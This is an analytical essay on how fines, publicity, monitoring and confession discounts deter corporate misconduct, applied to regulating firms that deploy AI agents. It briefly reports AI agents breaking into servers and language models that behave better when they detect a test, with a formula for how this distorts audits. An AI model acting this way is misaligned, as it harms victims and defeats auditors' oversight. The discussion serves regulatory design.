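A fine can change the conduct of firms that did not receive it. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward tested this in a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, which must measure what they discharge into rivers and report it to the regulator every month. When a state's regulator fined one mill, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two thirds in the following year. The effect on the other mills was almost as large as on the fined mill. Warning letters and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

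Their explanation is that a fine changes the regulator's reputation. Mills in the same state answer to the same officials, so a fine on one shows the others that those officials are willing to punish. It may be that regulators impose fines when violations are unusually high and would have fallen anyway. That could account for some of the drop, but it would not explain why penalties without money did nothing. Because the mills reported monthly, a mill that broke its limit knew that the regulator would see it, and the only open question was whether the regulator would act.

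Johnson's later study (2020) separates the effect of publicity from that of the fine's size. From 2009 the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, issued a press release whenever its proposed penalties against a workplace reached a cutoff, in most regions $40,000. Workplaces just below and just above the cutoff are much alike, except that only the second group was publicised. Other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of a publicised case had 73% fewer violations at later inspections than those near an unpublicised one, and injuries fell too. O'Neill, who accuses HSE of naming and shaming too little, quotes Johnson's estimate that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

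This is strong evidence about the effect of publicity, because the fine was almost the same on both sides of the cutoff. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if every fine came with a press release. Part of the effect may have come from novelty, and readers may pay less attention as announcements become common. The effect was also local and confined to one industry. A warehouse manager who reads about a fine at a nearby warehouse can imagine being inspected too, but may draw no lesson from a fine on a software firm in another country.

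In an older example, a 1981 study of bread prices in American cities by Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak found that a federal price-fixing case was followed by lower markups on bread in other cities nearby. Criminal fines were small then, and the researchers attributed the effect to private lawsuits, which tended to follow a government case and let buyers recover three times their losses. The size of the payment mattered here, but only after a visible prosecution had made payment likely.

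### Penalties that grow with each offence

An authority that can't punish every violation heavily can save its heaviest penalties for repeat offenders. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels the worst offenders "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines until they fix the problem. To estimate the effect of this escalation, Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) modelled how each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, fitted the model to plants' records, and then simulated an EPA that treated every violation alike. With total fines unchanged, the damage from pollution rose by 164%.

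The figure comes from a simulation, so its accuracy depends on the model's estimates of what cleaner equipment costs each plant. The logic is still persuasive, because a modest first fine is a stronger penalty if it also brings years of close attention, and the authority concentrates its scarce inspectors where they matter.

The benefit of escalation depends on catching the first offence. Suppose a first fine led an authority to watch Deployer A so closely that any later violation had a 50% chance of a €60 million fine. Deployer A would then buy its €6 million of safeguards at once, since the expected penalty without them would be €30 million a year. But if the chance of the first fine is 5% a year, the average wait for it is 20 years. Escalation works on American power plants and refineries because the EPA already knows where they are and what they emit.

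Other research on the Clean Air Act is less encouraging. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites Atkinson's estimate that the largest violations are profitable even after the firm has paid its fines. If so, no increase in detection would deter them, because the critical probability is above 100%. The two findings are compatible because fines can persuade many plants to fix small violations that are cheap to fix, yet be far too low to deter the few most profitable ones. An authority that looked only at the number of violations would consider the fines a success, even though most of the damage might come from the violations they had failed to deter.

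Admati and colleagues also explain why larger fines may achieve less than expected. In their model, shareholders set a manager's pay, and the manager then chooses how much of the firm's effort goes into a harmful activity. If the activity is still profitable after fines, shareholders respond to a higher fine by rewriting the pay contract, which can undo much or even all of the reduction in harm. Firms can offset fines on managers too, much as Hylton argued they could offset the risk of prison. If the head of online sales at Deployer A faced a 5% chance of a €200,000 fine, a yearly bonus of €10,000 would compensate for that risk, and the company would still save €6 million.

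The model assumes that shareholders, or the directors who act for them, know about the misconduct and want it to continue. This assumption fits a bank that profits from money laundering better than a retailer whose agent misreads a price list. The model also stops applying once the expected fine exceeds the gain, because shareholders would then pay managers to obey the law. It is therefore an argument against moderate increases in fines, but in favour of increases large enough to make misconduct unprofitable. Managers may also fear disgrace or prison so much that no bonus would persuade them to break the law.

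### Privacy fines and share prices

The GDPR has had a turnover-based cap on fines since 2018 and would be the most natural place to look for effects on technology firms. Much of the evidence, however, concerns investors. In *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues studied 25 announcements of fines on listed companies in 2019. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market from the previous 120 trading days, then measured how far the price departed from that pattern after the announcement.

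From the day a fine was announced through the third day after, shares fell on average by about 1% more than expected, and 19 of the 25 companies lost value. By the tenth day, the average effect was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average fine was about 0.15% of the company's revenue and the largest was just over 1%, while the cap was 4%.

The paper puts the average loss of market value at €1.2 billion, many times the average fine of nearly €17 million. But €19 billion of the total came from one company, Google's parent Alphabet, after a fine of €50 million. Without Alphabet, the average would be a little under €0.5 billion. Shares can easily move by a few per cent in four days for reasons unrelated to a fine. The paper also tested ten periods and based its further analysis on the one with the largest fall, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

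Even a lasting 1% fall in share price might not change much for Deployer A. If investors valued the company at 15 times its yearly profit, or €900 million, the fall would cost them €9 million. A fine at the GDPR's average rate of 0.15% would add €3 million. The total of €12 million would put the critical probability at 50%, far above the 5% assumed for Deployer A. The fine alone would be half of what Deployer A saves. An unlisted company has no share price to worry about.

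Share prices also reflect what investors expect rather than what companies do. Some evidence on conduct comes from laws that require firms to tell people when their data has leaked. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet. Ford and colleagues cite a study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti which found that the laws reduced identity theft by more than 6% on average. They also cite Murciano-Goroff's finding that Californian companies responded to their state's law by running web server software that was at most 2.8% newer. These effects are real but small, and part of the fall in identity theft probably came from victims who protected themselves once they knew. Neither study measures the effect of fines, since the laws work by making breaches visible.

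### Cartel fines and repeat offenders

The European Commission's fines for price-fixing are among the largest that any regulator imposes, but researchers disagree about whether they exceed the cartels' gains. Emmanuel Combe and Constance Monnier examined 64 cartels that the Commission punished between 1975 and 2009 and concluded that the fines were too low overall. Marie-Laure Allain, Marcel Boyer, Rachidi Kotchoni and Jean-Pierre Ponssard replied that a considerable share of recent fines was high enough. Much of the disagreement is about the probability of detection, p, and in particular whether to assess a cartel's total gain using the yearly probability or the higher probability over the cartel's whole life.

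The Commission's basic fine is a percentage of the firm's yearly sales in the affected market, multiplied by the number of years, plus roughly one more year's worth as a deterrent. In Florian Smuda's study of European cartels, the average overcharge was about 20% of the price. At that overcharge, a firm that sold €100 million a year through a cartel for six years would gain at most €120 million. At a rate of 16%, its basic fine would be €112 million, nearly as much. But if the chance of detection is 15% a year, or 62% over the six years, the expected fine is about €69 million, so the cartel is profitable. The fine would have to be about €194 million for the expected fine to equal the gain. Firms that confess get a discount, but damages claims from customers add to the total cost, sometimes by more than the discount.

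If fines deter cartels, firms that have paid one should rarely reoffend. John Connor classed as repeat offenders nearly one in five of the companies that authorities around the world punished for international cartels between 1990 and 2009. For the United States, however, three Justice Department officials, Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, found no company that had been convicted since 1999 and then caught in a new cartel.

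The results differ partly because repeat offending is defined differently in each. Connor's count includes firms that belonged to several cartels at the same time and were punished for them one after another. Such a firm had not yet been fined when it joined the second cartel, so its record cannot show whether a fine would have stopped it. But the American result covers only detected cartels, and a firm with one conviction may have learned to hide the next cartel better. The United States also imprisons managers for price-fixing, so even if convicted firms there never reoffended, that would not show the effect of fines alone.

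### Certainty against size

In a 2016 systematic review of studies of corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and co-authors found that laws and punitive sanctions had little consistent effect on their own. Regular inspections worked better, particularly when the regulator also advised the industry on how to comply, and a mixture of measures worked best. The review pools offences as different as pollution, fraud and unsafe workplaces, and many of the underlying studies had weak designs, so the lack of a consistent effect is partly due to poor measurement.

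The same reservation applies to the familiar conclusion that certainty of punishment deters better than severity. Certainty has been tested more rigorously, because California chose workplaces by lottery and OSHA's cutoff separated near-identical cases. No comparable study has raised fines for a random group of companies while holding the chance of punishment constant. The British guideline came nearest, but it raised fines just as convictions were falling. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that increases in visible enforcement have measurably reduced violations. The effect of larger fines alone is largely unknown.

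The effect of raising the probability of detection, p, depends on the size of the fine, f. The fined paper mills paid real money, and letters without fines achieved nothing. In Gujarat, more inspection without more punishment also achieved almost nothing, and both results fit the formula p × f. Where fines already exceed the saving several times over, as a fine at the 3% cap would for Deployer A, the evidence supports raising p. Where the gain is larger than any likely fine, as in Atkinson's estimate for the biggest polluters, raising p cannot help until f rises.

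How far these findings carry over to AI agents depends on how similar the settings are.

| Setting | Who can check | How visible the harm is | How fast the technology changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Inspectors on site, and workers themselves | High, as the victim knows who the employer is | Slowly |
| Paper mills | Regulators, from monthly readings | High, as the mill must measure it | Slowly |
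| Price-fixing | Almost nobody without a confession | Low, as buyers see only the price | Slowly |
| Data protection | Mainly the firm | Low until the firm reports a breach | Fast |
| Deployer A's sales agent | The firm, or inspectors who make test purchases | Low for each customer, high in a sample | Very fast |
| Test agents at an AI laboratory | Mainly the laboratory | Low, unless the victim has good security | Very fast |

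Deployer A's agent resembles a cartel in that a single customer rarely sees the overcharge. But the agent leaves a record of every sale, and an authority with regular access to those records would be in much the same position as the regulators of the paper mills. The large effects that Shimshack and Ward found are a reasonable guide to what fines could do if the authority has this access, but a poor guide if it does not. The nearest match for test agents inside a laboratory is data protection, where the authority mostly relies on what the firm tells it and the measured effects on conduct are small.

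The effects of publicity may carry over to AI agents better than those of inspection. Many deployers run the same few models, so a published fine over a fault in one retailer's agent would warn every other retailer using that agent and give the provider a reason to correct the fault for all of them at once. A fine for an unguarded saw does not lead to a shared fix like this. But in the American studies, the effect on neighbouring firms depended on their seeing themselves as similar to the punished firm, with the same regulator and the same kind of business. Dozens of national authorities will enforce the AI Act against deployers, so a Portuguese hotel may not see a fine in Finland as relevant to it.

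The largest difference between workplaces and AI agents is how fast they change. A guard rail that an employer installs after an inspection will still be there ten years later, so one visit protects workers for years. If a fine or an inspection makes a firm more careful with its AI agent only until the agent's next update, an authority would have to return far more often than California's safety inspectors do, and much more often than once in 50 years.

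## Whether firms respond with safeguards or paperwork

A paper mill that reports its discharges every month can hardly escape a fine except by discharging less, but a firm that runs an AI agent usually has cheaper options than safeguards. It can buy paper compliance, documents and procedures that satisfy an inspector without making the agent safer, or spend on avoidance, which makes the firm harder to catch or punish.

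### Where a threatened firm spends its money

A firm that cares only about money spends each euro where it most reduces the expected penalty. For Deployer A, safeguards cost €6 million a year and end the overcharging. Suppose the authority judges firms mainly by their paperwork. For €0.5 million a year, Deployer A could produce a risk register, a testing policy and training certificates that would persuade the authority to drop three in five cases, cutting the sanction probability from 5% to 2%. For €1 million, it could delete its agent's logs after a week and pay lawyers to contest every request for information, which would defeat two in five cases. Doing both would cut the probability to 1.2%.

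The table gives Deployer A's total yearly cost, including the expected fine.

| Response | Sanction probability | Fine of €60 million | Fine of €100 million | Fine of €200 million | Fine of €400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | €3.0 million | €5.0 million | €10.0 million | €20.0 million |
| Paperwork | 2% | €1.7 million | €2.5 million | €4.5 million | €8.5 million |
| Avoidance | 3% | €2.8 million | €4.0 million | €7.0 million | €13.0 million |
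| Paperwork and avoidance | 1.2% | €2.2 million | €2.7 million | €3.9 million | €6.3 million |
| Safeguards | 0% | €6.0 million | €6.0 million | €6.0 million | €6.0 million |

A fine below about €17 million does not change Deployer A's behaviour. Between €17 million and €125 million, it buys paperwork, and from €125 million to €375 million it adds avoidance. It buys safeguards only above €375 million, although €120 million would have been enough if paperwork and avoidance had made no difference. Under Britain's 10% cap, which is €200 million for Deployer A, it would spend €1.5 million each year on paperwork and avoidance while its customers still lost €20 million.

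Real spending is hard to sort into safeguards and paperwork. A written testing plan may lead staff to run the tests, and a lawyer who contests an authority's request may be right. But when the authority sees a firm's documents and not its behaviour, a larger fine can lead the firm to produce more documents without improving its safeguards.

Avoidance also wastes money. When the fine in the example rises from €100 million to €200 million, Deployer A spends another €1 million on avoidance, which doesn't benefit customers. The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that this waste can make the best fine lower than the most an offender could pay. An authority can also make avoidance harder, for instance by requiring firms to keep their logs.

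### Why a larger fine can discourage monitoring

A firm that monitors its AI agent closely will prevent some harm, but it will also create evidence of the harm that still occurs. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyzes this tradeoff for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring discourages employees from committing crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the remaining crimes and penalize the company for them. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

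An AI agent creates the same problem. Suppose a monitoring system cuts the chance of overcharging in a given year from 60% to 30%, but its records raise the chance of a fine for each episode from 5% to 15%. Deployer A's yearly chance of paying a fine would rise from 3% to 4.5%. With a €60 million fine, the system would add €0.9 million to the expected penalty even though it halved the chance of overcharging. With a €200 million fine, it would add €3 million.

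Arlen and Kraakman (1997) studied the usual remedy, which is to make the penalty depend on what the firm did to prevent, find and report wrongdoing. American lawmakers were already moving that way, notably in the federal sentencing guidelines for companies. If the monitoring system costs Deployer A €1 million a year, the authority could make monitoring worthwhile by cutting the fine for firms that monitor from €60 million to about €17 million. Or it could keep that fine at €60 million and charge firms that do not monitor €125 million, which avoids reducing what firms pay for causing harm.

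Either version requires the authority to know whether the monitoring is real. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that courts and agencies usually do not know, so the law encourages compliance structures that reduce liability without reducing misconduct. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen opposes a compliance defence, which would let a company escape conviction by pointing to its programme. She favours prosecuting responsible officers and making agreements in which prosecutors hold back charges.

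Hamdani and Klement find that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might also discourage monitoring within it. A partner may prefer not to discover a colleague's fraud if they believe a prosecution could destroy the firm, as the Enron prosecution destroyed Arthur Andersen. Engineers at an AI company who hold much of their wealth in its shares could likewise prefer not to find a log that shows an agent breaking into somebody's server.

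### How a pay rise can undo a fine

Even if the authority fines the right conduct, the firm decides how much of the fine its managers bear. Admati and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example in which a manager divides effort between a useful activity and a harmful one, both with diminishing returns. Without fines, the shareholders give the manager 0.4% of profits, and 36% of the effort goes into the harmful activity. That activity earns the firm 1.8 units and causes 9 units of harm to other people.

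The state then takes about 13% of the profit from the harmful activity. If the manager's profit share stays the same, the harmful share of effort falls to 26% and the harm falls by 15%. But the manager also works less overall, because the profit share is now worth less. When shareholders raise it to 0.42% to restore the lost effort, the harmful share of effort rises back to 30%, and the harm ends up only 9% lower than before the fine. The raise cancels almost two fifths of the improvement. Shareholders can cause this without ordering the manager to break the law, because a slightly larger profit share is an ordinary way to keep a manager working.

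A stricter rule can also increase harm if the fine stays the same. In another version of the model, the firm pays a fixed fine of 0.25 whenever the harmful activity exceeds a limit. As the limit falls from 36% of effort to about 10%, the firm complies. Below 10%, complying costs more than the fine, so the firm returns to 36% and pays the fine. A regulator that cut the tolerated rate of wrong charges from 1% to 0.1% without raising the penalty could get the same response.

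Genuine safeguards can also increase total harm, for a related reason. If the fine is a fixed fraction of the harm and too small to make the activity unprofitable, a firm that cuts harm per unit by 20% also pays a smaller fine per unit, so it expands. With the example's figures, total harm rises by about a quarter. A deployer whose agent made fewer mistakes might likewise give it many more customers. That expansion would matter less for a sales agent that does mostly useful work than for the activity in the model, whose harm always exceeds its benefit.

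In the example, a fine on the manager would deter the extra misconduct only if the shareholders could not promise to pay it themselves. A fine of 0.04 is twice what the manager earns. Without that promise, the shareholders would have to raise the manager's profit share from 0.4% to 9.3% to make the misconduct worthwhile for the manager. This would cost them 0.44, and the extra misconduct earns only 0.43, so they would give up. Paying the fine themselves would cost them only 0.04.

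Many companies promise to indemnify their directors and executives. Admati and colleagues quote Alphabet's promise to do so as far as Delaware law permits. Delaware requires insurance policies to exclude deliberate crime or fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final judgment, and few cases get that far. Volkswagen paid to settle criminal charges against two of its executives. A prison sentence is harder for a company to offset, but the standard of proof is high and prosecutors often fail to convict senior managers. Fines on managers therefore deter much better where the law forbids the company to pay them.

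### Discounts for compliance and confession

American prosecutors now offer companies large rewards for cooperation. Since May 2025 the Justice Department has guaranteed not to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problems. In 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan made a similar offer for fraud, and it can apply even if whistleblowers or journalists have already exposed the case.

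Admati and colleagues test such offers in a model where a firm misbehaves in each period until it is caught, and the chance of being caught is 40% each time. A compliance programme can raise that chance to 60% and earns a discount of up to 40% on the fine. Separately, the firm can confess and pay a reduced fine. The table shows the change in total harm compared with no discount, calculated from the paper's results.

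| Fine as a share of the illegal profit | Voluntary programme with discount | Same programme, compulsory and without discount | Half off for confessing | 90% off for confessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | +22% | −28% | +17% | +47% |
| 33% | −17% | −28% | −2% | −1% |
| 17% | No change, as the firm declines | −28% | −1% | −1% |

Discounting the fine for firms that confess ends the harm sooner through earlier detection, but the lower fine makes each period of misconduct more profitable, so the firm does more of it. When the fine takes 67% of the profit, the discount shortens the misconduct by a third but nearly triples its intensity. If confessing halves the fine, the firm plans to misbehave for two periods and report itself at the start of the next, unless somebody catches it first. If the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, discounts never reduce the harm, because a firm comes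 forward only when that costs it less than silence.

These results apply to a firm that chooses its misconduct in advance and still profits after the fine. Discounts are easier to justify when firms cause harm by accident. A deployer that finds a pricing error cannot go back and enlarge it to exploit the discount, although it may have spent less on prevention because it expected a discount. Reporting the error also lets victims get their money back and warns other users of the same agent.

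Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the general case for lower fines for firms that confess in 1994. If the fine for confessing is almost equal to the expected fine for staying silent, breaking the rule costs a firm about as much as before, and the authority saves the cost of an investigation. Admati and colleagues agree that savings on enforcement matter, but want authorities to weigh them against the extra harm.

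Some evidence is favourable. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that American facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance after reporting their own environmental violations and promising to police themselves. Firms that confess may be more conscientious to begin with, so the study supports penalty discounts more strongly for firms that have made mistakes than for those that profit from breaking the law.

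Admati and colleagues conclude from their tables that compulsory monitoring works better than rewards for monitoring. American power plants, for example, must report key pollutants every hour and face penalties if they do not. The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems take the same approach.

### Cookie notices and privacy policies

The GDPR offers an unusually clear test of what firms spend money on when fines rise, because anyone can see whether they comply with some of its duties but not others. Websites that want to track visitors for advertising must ask first, and must make refusing as easy as accepting. Anyone can see whether a cookie notice has a button for refusing, but to find out whether the site respects the refusal, an inspector has to click the button and examine what the site stores afterwards.

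*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the cookie notices of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. Among sites that showed a notice throughout, the share that let visitors refuse rose from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024. In France, the number of compliant sites rose by 16% within three months of the regulator's ruling against Google and Meta at the end of 2021, and by another 22% by September 2022. Enforcement seems to have improved the part of compliance that regulators could see, although one of the researchers works for the French regulator.

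Fines were not the only influence on compliance. Denmark had the highest share of sites with a way to refuse cookies, 61%, though the study's data include no cookie fines there. Across countries, compliance was more closely correlated with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cases (0.42). These correlations cover only 23 countries and do not show cause and effect, but guidance is inexpensive to publish, and a firm that knows which button to add may add it without being fined.

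Compliance was much worse after visitors clicked. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built software that visited 97,000 popular websites, clicked the buttons in their cookie notices and checked the cookies. About 57% of notices gave no way to refuse. Of the sites that offered a refusal, 65% probably collected data even after the visitor refused. These figures suggest that about 15% of notices both offered a refusal and respected it. More popular sites were more likely to have a refusal button and to state properly why they collected data, but they were also more likely to ignore the visitor's choice.

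This is strong evidence that visible compliance can be a poor guide to conduct. It is weaker evidence of deliberate deceit, because a badly configured website can ignore a refusal by accident. The study also covers a single year, so it cannot show whether sites became more or less honest as fines grew. Visible compliance is also incomplete. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), an audit of British websites, found that 33% of notices offered no direct way to refuse and another 17% made refusing less prominent than accepting.

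Privacy policies show the same split between what is easy and what is hard to check. The GDPR requires firms to disclose certain facts about their use of data, and to do so in clear and plain language. An inspector can easily check whether the facts are there, but it is harder to judge whether the language is plain. In *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024) model a regulator that can check only one of the two duties and a firm that anticipates which one. They test the model on 585,000 versions of the privacy policies of 75,000 German firms between 2014 and 2021. After the GDPR, the policies covered 50% more topics and contained 80% more disclosure, but readability barely changed.

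Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, find that the average readability of firms' policies fell by 3% to 4% on a standard German scale. Fewer than three policies in ten would pass a standard equivalent to the one Texas sets for insurance contracts. The regulation's own German text would fail by a wide margin. It scores 9, while the firms' policies averaged 36 before the regulation took effect.

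Germany's 16 states enforce the same law with the same maximum fines, but their regulators have very different budgets. Ganglmair and colleagues find that firms in states with better-funded regulators wrote more readable policies than firms elsewhere, but did not disclose more. The extra funding therefore improved compliance with the readability duty, which is harder to check. The effect was modest, since readability fell in every state, but it came without any change in the maximum fine.

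### What compliance programmes achieve

Research on companies' internal programmes is also discouraging. Krawiec reviewed the research and found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. In 2002 Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their records of safety violations, and found that the programmes did not reduce violations. Companies with bad records may have adopted fuller programmes in response, which would hide some benefit.

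Whether firms keep a promise to police themselves seems to depend more on their setting than on the programme they join. Short and Toffel (2010) followed American industrial sites that had made this promise to the Environmental Protection Agency. Sites with the worst records were the least likely to keep it. Sites were more likely to keep it where regulators inspected heavily, so self-policing worked best as an addition to inspection.

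### Which duties a file can satisfy

Many of the AI Act's duties produce documents, and an inspector can learn much more about some of them by testing the agent.

| Duty | What the firm's file can show | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | A policy and a screenshot | Whether the notice appears in every language and on every channel |
| Preventing sexual images of people without their consent | A description of the filters | Whether determined users still get through |
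| Human oversight of high-risk systems | The reviewer's name and a list of approvals | Whether the reviewer stops a mistake that an inspector has planted |
| Managing the risks of high-risk systems | A risk register | Whether the listed precautions work on the agent now in use |
| Summarising a model's training data | The summary | Little, without access to the data |

Providers of most high-risk systems will assess their own conformity with the AI Act, so a national authority may not see their documentation until something has gone wrong. Reed and colleagues find that the AI Act and British rules on platforms, data and finance all rely mainly on firms' own governance. The firm identifies risks, installs safeguards, monitors for failures and corrects them. Each stage produces records even if the firm does it badly.

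Human approval of an agent's actions can turn from a safeguard into paperwork. Reed and colleagues warn that people may stop exercising independent judgment and approve whatever the AI suggests. A reviewer who has to approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. An inspector who read only the log would see 2,000 human decisions and find perfect compliance.

Larger fines make detailed logs riskier for the firms that keep them. Deployer A has no duty under the AI Act to keep any, so its cheapest lawful response to a higher penalty under consumer law might be to store its agent's conversations for less time. A minimum storage period would prevent this. The requirement would also have to cover the agent's instructions and model version, because a record of a wrong price is little help in identifying who could have prevented it.

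Disclosure carries a similar risk. In December 2026 the European Commission was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had published accounts of their agents' break-ins. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose, since Hugging Face had already gone to the police. Anthropic could have kept quiet, because the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. A rival that had found something similar and kept quiet would face no such proceedings, which gives firms a reason not to disclose. The Commission could reduce this incentive by treating Anthropic's search and prompt notification as a strong reason for a lower fine.

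Most of the known changes after the summer's incidents, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, were safeguards rather than documents. But no authority had fined either company, so fear of a fine is only one possible motive, along with embarrassment and the wish to keep customers and staff. Outside testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which shows why a company's own description of its safeguards is not enough.

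### Testing the agent that customers meet

Test purchases would make safeguards Deployer A's cheapest option. Suppose that inspectors regularly posed as customers, which raised the probability of a sanction to 15% and made the firm's files irrelevant. At a fine of €60 million, the 3% cap, doing nothing would cost Deployer A €9 million a year. Avoidance that still defeated two cases in five would cost €6.4 million, including the expected fine, while safeguards would cost €6 million. Deployer A would therefore buy safeguards, which it would not do even at a fine of €200 million if inspectors relied on its files.

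The tests have to look like ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Researchers found the difference by measuring cars on the road. Language models have also behaved differently when they detected signs of a test, and this can happen even if the firm does not intend it.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates how much this can distort an audit. If an agent fails in 10% of cases, recognises 80% of test cases and fails 90% less often when it does, the audit will measure a failure rate of

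**10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.8%**

The proposed remedy is a sealed audit. The auditor randomly chooses which of the agent's real cases to check and publishes an encrypted list of them before the first case arrives. Neither the agent nor the firm can tell which cases are on the list, and the auditor cannot change it later. The auditor then judges those cases and reveals the list.

A sealed audit fails if the firm controls the judging. Someone must also be able to tell afterwards whether each case went wrong, which is easy for prices but harder for legal advice. Auditing small groups of customers is also expensive. If a group makes up 1% of customers, measuring its failure rate from a sample of all customers takes a sample 100 times as large as one drawn only from that group.

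*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider can sometimes pass even an honestly run test by randomly mixing two models that would each fail it. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of up to 5% for German speakers and up to 5% for Polish speakers. One model errs 8% of the time in German and 2% in Polish, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that sends each customer to one of them with equal probability gets 5% for both groups without improving either model. A limit on the average error across both groups would prevent this, because any mix of two models that fail it also fails, but it would allow an agent that served one group badly. A regulator that wants to protect each group may therefore have to test every model separately, which requires the provider to disclose which ones it uses.

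### Making concealment cost more than candour

The AI Act's lower cap for misleading a national authority (1% of turnover, against 3% for most breaches) can make lying cheaper than admitting a breach. Suppose an authority always fines at the cap and asks a firm about a missing safeguard. An honest answer costs the firm 3% of turnover. A lie costs 4% if the authority exposes it and nothing otherwise, so lying is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 75%. If the authority exposed one lie in five, the fine for lying would have to be at least 12% of turnover for honesty to cost no more than lying. If the authority also halved the fine for firms that admitted the breach, 4.5% would be enough.

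deVadoss analyses a subtler kind of false statement. A firm that wants approval for an agent describes the work it will do, and the auditor tests it on that mixture. Suppose that the agent fails in 1% of simple orders and 20% of refund disputes, and that customers bring equal numbers of each. The true failure rate is 10.5%. If the firm declares that nine cases in ten will be simple orders, the audit will measure 2.9%.

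The proposed penalty compares the declaration with the cases that actually arrive. It uses a scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest forecast, and its cost rises with the square of the error. The largest failure rate that the firm would find it worth hiding is at most

**½ × (20% − 1%) × √(2V / λ)**

where V is the value of approval to the firm, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the 2 stands for the two kinds of work. If λ is 100 times V, the firm can hide at most 1.3 percentage points. To halve that, the regulator must quadruple the penalty. No finite penalty makes the firm perfectly honest, because a tiny exaggeration brings a small gain and an even smaller penalty. deVadoss tested the results only in simulations with artificial data, not on a real agent. The rule also needs a count of actual cases that the firm cannot alter, such as the records of the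 cloud company that hosts the agent.

The Environmental Protection Agency's policy for firms that report their own violations is a useful model. The agency can waive the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, but may still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. This avoids much of the problem in the Admati model, because a company that confesses does not keep its profit.

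Such an offer attracts few firms if the risk of discovery is low. If Deployer A confessed, it would refund €20 million and hand over the €6 million it had saved. If it kept quiet and the authority caught it, it would pay a €60 million fine and the same €20 million in refunds. Confessing would be cheaper only if the chance of a sanction were above about a third. Protection for disclosure is therefore most useful where inspectors already test agents or a victim is likely to notice.

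### Executives who answer for an agent

British financial regulation requires firms to name the senior managers responsible for each part of the business, and the regulator can fine those managers or ban them from the industry. A firm may not pay a fine the regulator imposes on its staff, which rules out the cheapest way to offset a manager's penalty in the model of Admati and colleagues. The firm could still raise the manager's salary, but that salary would end if the manager were banned.

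An AI law could copy this by requiring each large deployer to name an executive who decides what its agents may do and how much the firm spends on testing them. It would be unfair to punish the executive for a failure that nobody could have predicted, but the law could still hold them responsible for their own decisions, such as removing an approval step or cutting the monitoring budget.

Personal liability can also produce more paperwork. An executive who must prove that they took reasonable steps has an incentive to collect memos as evidence. If liability depends on knowledge, executives also benefit from not finding out about problems, which Admati and colleagues call "willful ignorance". The law could require the named executive to receive the results of independent tests every quarter and to record what the firm changed in response. If the next test found that the agent was still overcharging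 a tenth of its customers, the executive could not plead ignorance, and the authority could compare its own measurement with the firm's records.
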